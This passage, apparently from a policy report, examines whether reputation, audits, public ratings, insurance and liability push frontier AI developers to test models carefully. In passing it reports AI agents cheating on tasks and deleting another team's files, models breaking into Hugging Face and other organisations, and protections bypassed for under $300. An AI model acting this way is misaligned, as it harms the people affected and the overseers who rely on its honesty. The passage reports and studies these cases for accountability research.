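The other dispute was about staff, who are often the only people able to reveal that a developer skipped a test. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that the dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and working with independent experts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied retaliation and said an internal investigation had found violations involving sensitive information. The researchers dispute the circumstances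 of their departures.

Outsiders can't settle who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and with whom. But even a justified dismissal could make other staff more reluctant to talk. In the six-week example, Halden's managers expected outsiders to discover half of all break-ins. If frightened staff kept quiet and that figure fell to a quarter, the expected cost of a scandal would also halve. A developer can therefore protect its reputation either by taking more care or by making discovery less likely.

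### Reputation in Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares in the United States must warn investors about the risks. Anthropic's warnings, filed on 26 October 2026, came to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the warning that all these risks "could adversely affect our reputation and brand, business, financial condition, and results of operations".

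Warnings that something "could" damage a company's brand are standard and prove little. Lawyers list every risk because shareholders may sue over one that was left out, but rarely over one that was included needlessly. The warnings also don't state how likely the damage is or how large it would be, and both are needed to tell whether fear of it would outweigh the gain from an early release.

More specific warnings are more informative. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic warns its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, because customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. This is close to how punishment works in the theory of the reputation premium. However, the harm would come from Anthropic's refusal to drop a restriction, so fear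 of that harm would push the company towards fewer safeguards.

Mills also points to Anthropic's admission that its models' capabilities may advance "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. A company would be unlikely to say this in an advertisement. The State of AI argues that warnings about AI used to be an easy way for Anthropic to stand out, but that warnings in a prospectus carry legal liability. Liability may therefore have produced a more candid statement than concern for reputation would have. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

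Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. The filing is a prospectus, so harm to a hospital that never bought anything from Anthropic belongs in it only if that harm could also cost shareholders money. An analyst at the research firm Morningstar, in the firm's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, lists five ways this could happen: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers, the only one of the five that concerns reputation.

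Shareholders will also have limited power to punish Anthropic's managers. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and the founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Investors who dislike a decision can sell their shares but can't replace the board. This would protect managers who ignored a scandal just as much as those who accepted lower profits because they sincerely cared about safety.

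### Other reasons for the same decisions

Concern for reputation is one of several plausible motives in each of these cases. The table lists the main alternatives and the evidence that could distinguish between them.

| Decision | Other plausible motives | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Real alarm about its models; fear of resignations; federal review; liability for another break-in; the coming share sale | What managers wrote when they chose the length of each pause |
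| Anthropic's promise to rewrite part of its bill | Support in Congress; the coming share sale; a real drafting mistake | Whether Anthropic was already changing the wording before the leak |
| Anthropic's February policy change | Belief that stopping alone would not reduce the danger; legal risk under SB 53; pressure from rivals | Whether the old policy was about to force a pause |
| Late or missing safety documents | Belief that the model added little risk; haste; weak legal duties in 2025 | Dated test records from before the release |
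| Wording of Anthropic's risk report | Honest uncertainty; secrecy towards rivals; fear of alarming investors or regulators | Whether edits for the public version consistently made it more reassuring |
| OpenAI's dismissals | Protection of trade secrets; a wish to silence critics | How OpenAI treated staff who shared equally sensitive information that flattered it |

Sincere belief is particularly hard to rule out as a motive. Managers who think AI is dangerous would pause after a break-in even if no one had heard of it, and those who think a rival would do worse might drop a promise to stop.

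### Conduct that nobody sees

To use invented figures, suppose half of all developers are careful because they believe in it and the other half are careful only when people are watching. Both kinds will pause after a public scandal, so a pause doesn't help an observer tell them apart. An unannounced inspection of whether a developer finished its planned tests would help. If 90% of the sincere developers and 30% of the others would pass, a developer that passes is 75% likely to be sincere.

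Developers sometimes reveal lapses that outsiders would not have found. In August Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review by a security blogger. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, so fear of scandal could have made it close the gap sooner only by making it check its filters more often. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the company credit for revealing alarming facts it could have withheld, provided it isn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

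An uncensored review is not reassuring by itself either. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. However, they had seen only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic removed far more material later, when METR had seen much more than that report.

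Much of a developer's most dangerous work also happens before a release, and customers can't punish the developer for carelessness with a model they don't know exists. OpenAI disclosed in its August announcement that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models could use tools. METR found that one of the most useful dates in its investigation was the day most Anthropic employees gained access to a model, a date outsiders normally never learn.

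To isolate the effect of reputation, researchers would have to change what the public learns while keeping everything else the same. Before each flagship model was tested, a regulator could draw lots to decide whether to publish its full test records, and tell the developer the result. The regulator would receive the records either way. The developer's legal duties, staff, investors' plans and managers' beliefs would be the same for both groups of models, so if it tested the models with public records more thoroughly, the likely reason would be fear of what outsiders would think. Publication might also help victims sue, so the cleanest comparison would use test failures that had harmed nobody.

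Five developers that each released five flagships a year would provide 25 models a year. Suppose that in the first year they completed every planned test for 11 of the 12 models with published records but only 8 of the 13 with confidential ones. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the second year's results were the same, the probability over both years combined would be about one in fifty.

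## Audits, public ratings, insurance and liability as supports for reputation

Few customers could interpret a frontier developer's full test records, even if a regulator published them. A certificate from an outside expert would be easier to use, and a thorough expert might expose careless testing before it harmed anyone. But a certificate describes a company or product at one moment, and a frontier developer may release its next flagship model only weeks later.

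### Certificates that expire

*Dynamic Certification and Reputation for Quality* (Marinovic, Skrzypacz and Varas, 2018) models a firm that can pay a certifier to reveal its current quality. Buyers can't see that quality or what the firm spends on it. They expect a good firm to get certified from time to time, so they become suspicious if it doesn't.

Buyers' suspicion can lead to an "over-certification trap", in which a firm can't certify less often without looking as if its quality has slipped. Suppose a certificate costs $5 million and buyers' trust is worth $40 million a year (both figures are invented). The firm keeps $35 million if buyers expect one certificate a year, but nothing if they expect eight. Marinovic and colleagues find that good firms in this trap earn less than they would if certificates didn't exist, so they have less reason to invest in quality. Cheaper certificates don't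 help, because firms then certify more often.

An industry can avoid the trap by agreeing on how long a certificate lasts. Firms waste money on tests if the period is too short, but if it is too long, a newly certified firm can neglect quality because what it does today will hardly affect its next test. Accreditation for American health plans can last three years. A frontier developer that releases five flagship models a year would release about 15 in that time.

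The theory assumes that quality persists, which is more plausible for a developer's practices than for its models. Suppose a developer replaces its flagship model five times a year and overhauls its safety practices once every four years, on average and at random times. Three months after an audit, there is a 29% chance that the audited model is still the flagship and a 94% chance that the audited practices are still in use. After a year, the chances are 78% for the practices and under 1% for the model. An annual certificate could therefore make sense for a developer's practices, but a certificate for a model would have to be renewed with every release.

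Delay would be a bigger obstacle to certifying every model than audit fees. At $5 million each, three certificates a year would cost Halden $15 million, against a margin of $1 billion per release cycle. But if each audit delayed a release by six weeks, and Halden lost the $60 million advantage of going first each time, the delays would cost it $180 million a year. Auditors could avoid much of that cost by working alongside the company's own testers.

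### What AI auditors can conclude

No AI audit can reveal quality perfectly, as a certificate does in the theory. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels so outsiders know how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What auditors can assess | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
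| 2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | The full range of systems, processes and risks, taking still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | The same, with enough certainty to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A level 1 auditor might never learn that Halden's testers had asked for six more weeks. A level 2 auditor who interviewed staff and read the records of safety decisions would be more likely to find out, but Halden could still mislead that auditor.

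Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organization, partly because a model can do harm before its release, as an OpenAI model did at Hugging Face. They also warn that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks, so they propose that each finding come with the conditions under which it stays valid and lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, review major releases and incidents as they happened, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. This would suit the pace of AI releases, but it is only a plan, and several of its many authors work for organizations that assess AI companies.

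Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard existed in September 2026 for what a rigorous audit involves. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish what they found. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, objected that auditors who shared an office with the staff would become their friends. He also thought an audit team needed an expert for every role in the development team, and such people are scarce.

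An audit can detect unsafe practices before they cause harm, and the auditor already knows whose practices they are. But customers benefit only if they learn the audit's conclusions. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic withhold proprietary or security-sensitive material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that outsiders would find it hard to check whether the company had followed that rule.

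### How to pay an auditor who may find nothing

Governments could subsidise auditors but may not know which ones are good. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) studies this problem with a model of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor chooses whether to invest in good detection methods, and each company sees that choice before deciding whether to be careful.

Suppose a thorough audit costs $1 million more to perform than a superficial one, which never detects anything. If the government pays every auditor $2 million, those who do superficial audits still earn $1 million more than those who do thorough ones, so the subsidy doesn't increase the incentive to be thorough.

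Paying auditors only when they catch unsafe behavior can prevent a lasting market for good audits, even though it seems better value. Companies behave well when they face a thorough auditor, who then catches nobody and earns nothing. Thorough auditors therefore give up, and companies can skimp on safety again. Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor except those found to have missed something they should have caught.

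In the example, a superficial auditor saves $1 million but risks losing the $2 million payment. A thorough audit is then more profitable if the government discovers more than half of the faults that superficial auditors miss. If the government discovered only 2% of them, it would have to offer more than $50 million an audit. The scheme therefore still depends on detecting faults, though the government does this rather than customers. Bova et al. acknowledge that the scheme requires a strong capacity to monitor the market. They also find that incentives work less well with about ten AI companies than with 50, and there are fewer than ten at the frontier.

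Auditors paid by the companies they audit may not want to be too accurate. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* shows that a monopoly certifier's profit can fall as its reputation for accuracy grows, because weak sellers stop applying. A second certifier reduces this problem if each seller uses only one certifier, but may make it worse if sellers get several certificates.

In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also promised to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. The promises are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. If OpenAI keeps to its median gap between flagship models, its next one would be due on 31 January, so an auditor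 hired at the deadline would have a month to examine it.

### Certifying what happens after release

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to judge what AI systems do in real use, including whether they help people, instead of only checking a company's procedures. Without such certification, they argue, buyers discount every company's claims equally, and a company that spends more on safety can't charge more for it. They also doubt that voluntary disclosure can solve the problem, because a company that documents its model's weaknesses gives useful material to rivals and people who want to sue it.

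Their approach suits qualities that show up quickly, such as whether an AI system gives patients accurate advice. The risk of rare, severe failures would be as hard for a certifier to judge as for a customer, because months of good results are little evidence about it and the model may be replaced before there is enough.

Buyers respond to certificates for ordinary products. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein and McManus, 2013) found that a "top rated seller" badge on eBay's British site helped sellers most when they had short records and few competitors had the badge. If all six companies hire auditors, having an auditor won't set any of them apart, so customers would need to see the audit results.

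### Ratings that anyone can look up

Public ratings don't need a developer's permission. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a tracker of its own safety tests, on 1 December 2026. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which the agent had to free up shared storage and deleted files that another team was still using.

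The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. Twice a year, experts score nine companies from 0 to 4 in six areas, with the stated aim of creating "reputational pressure". The table combines the two ratings. The 2026 index figures come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The cheating rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

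| Developer | Index, summer 2025 | Index, summer 2026 | Cheating rate in Gray Swan's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5: 4.1% each |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | 1.23 | Failing grade | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

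Umbrella brands help deter unsafe releases only if customers treat one model's faults as evidence about the company's other models. In this test, the company name is informative for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models took the first seven places. It is a poor guide for Google, because Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and a customer who judged one by the other would have been badly wrong. Flash models are Google's cheaper line, and this one belongs to an earlier generation, so the gap may reflect size and age more than care, but customers see the Gemini name on both.

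Another test found a similar order among developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI on 29 July, reports how much it cost to get past four models' protections against helping with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The protections of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for less than $300. Within 36 days, Anthropic and OpenAI had replaced the two models that passed. If developers rank in much the same order across tests and model generations, a rating is still useful after the model has been replaced.

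Gray Swan had results for GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after its release, so automated tests can keep up with flagship models. These tests mainly help detect faults, and only the faults they look for. A developer could train its models to do well on a known type of test, though Gray Swan keeps the individual tasks private. The index appears only twice a year, but it grades practices, which change more slowly than models.

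It is less clear that the ratings change what developers do. The three leading companies' index scores rose by 0.02 to 0.25 points in a year, too little to show much pressure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers in the same edition of the index said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause at dangerous thresholds.

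Evidence that buyers use such ratings is also weak. xAI received its failing grade in July 2026, yet its share of Ramp's businesses rose from about 3% in June to 6.3% in October. Those businesses may never have seen the grade, or may have cared more about price. Gray Swan's tracker is too new to have influenced many purchases, but it may sway buyers more than the index does, because an agent that cheats or deletes files harms the customer who pays for it. Investors might use ratings too. In the 2026 survey of venture-capital practitioners that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, only 27% thought they had in-house expertise in responsible AI.

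### Making the company pay for harm to outsiders

Customers may ignore a break-in at a hospital they have never heard of, but the hospital can sue. Suppose a break-in would cost the hospital $1 billion. Releasing early raises the chance of a break-in by 12 percentage points and the expected harm by $120 million, twice the $60 million Halden gains. Halden would wait if courts made it pay for every break-in.

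But courts can't order compensation from a company nobody has identified. If outsiders trace only a quarter of break-ins to Halden, its expected damages rise by only $30 million, and it releases the model. Setting damages at four times the harm would make up for the missed cases. Liability can replace the pressure missing when customers don't care, but by itself it doesn't help outsiders detect break-ins or trace them to a company.

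Liability still applies when models change, because a company owes damages even after withdrawing the model that caused the harm. However, a court may take years to decide a case, and a retired model is harder to examine.

An insurer that knew about the testers' warning would charge Halden about $30 million more for releasing early, so Halden would pay for the risk before anything went wrong. If the insurer didn't know, it would charge the same either way, and Halden would have less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance. Trout lists remedies, including inspecting the company, leaving it to bear part of each loss and refusing to pay if it broke the policy's terms. But insurers have also encouraged box-ticking and underpriced risks to win customers. A one-year policy would cover about five flagships, so the insurer would have to reassess the risk at each release or judge the company's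 practices as a whole.

Trout expects insurance to add the most where reputation is weakest, in catastrophes that harm people other than customers. In the earlier example, testing that cut the chance of a $500 billion accident by one percentage point was worth only $320 million to Halden, because Halden could lose no more than its future margin. If the law required Halden to carry $100 billion of insurance, the same testing would save it about $1 billion in premiums, so Halden would be willing to spend $400 million on the testing.

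Halden would not buy that much cover voluntarily, because most of it would pay for harm beyond what Halden could pay for itself. Trout therefore proposes requiring a few major developers to carry insurance, preferably through an insurer they own together. Because the owners would pay for one another's accidents, each would have a reason to check on the others, which would reduce the free-riding that weakens a collective reputation. The proposal would also bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned.

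Somebody would still have to estimate the one percentage point. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% if the annual risk is 0.1%, and 82% if it is 2%. An insurer could hardly tell the two risks apart from such a record, although the correct premium for the higher risk is 20 times that for the lower. It would have to rely on audits and expert judgement, so its premiums would reflect the risk only if the audits were good.

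American law may soon increase developers' liability. A draft of the SAFE AI Act would make them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That would fit a case like Hugging Face better than a criminal's deliberate use of a model to attack a hospital. Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months. At their recent pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would each release seven or eight flagship models in that time. Two rival bills rely on independent organisations to test models, and one of those bills would require approval before each release.

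### What developers have to disclose

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but it helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to send regulators a safety report on each new model and to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

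Reporting an incident within 15 days is fast enough for a model that remains the top model for about 75 days, if the developer notices the incident. Reporting rules can't help when neither the developer nor the victim knows that anything has happened. OpenAI took several days to notice that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered learned of it only from Anthropic.

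The rules reduce the advantage of keeping quiet, because careful developers are no longer the only ones reporting incidents. But a duty to report incidents can also discourage developers from looking for them, unless auditors check how well developers monitor their models.

Federal incident reporting in the United States is still at an early stage. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force asked one of its members to set up a way to report incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

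Much of this information reaches officials but not customers. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the yearly summaries the state will publish from 2027 must be anonymous. Confidentiality may make developers more candid, and it gives regulators, who can impose penalties, a better view of the industry. But a bank choosing between Halden and a rival will not learn from the summaries which of them had incidents.
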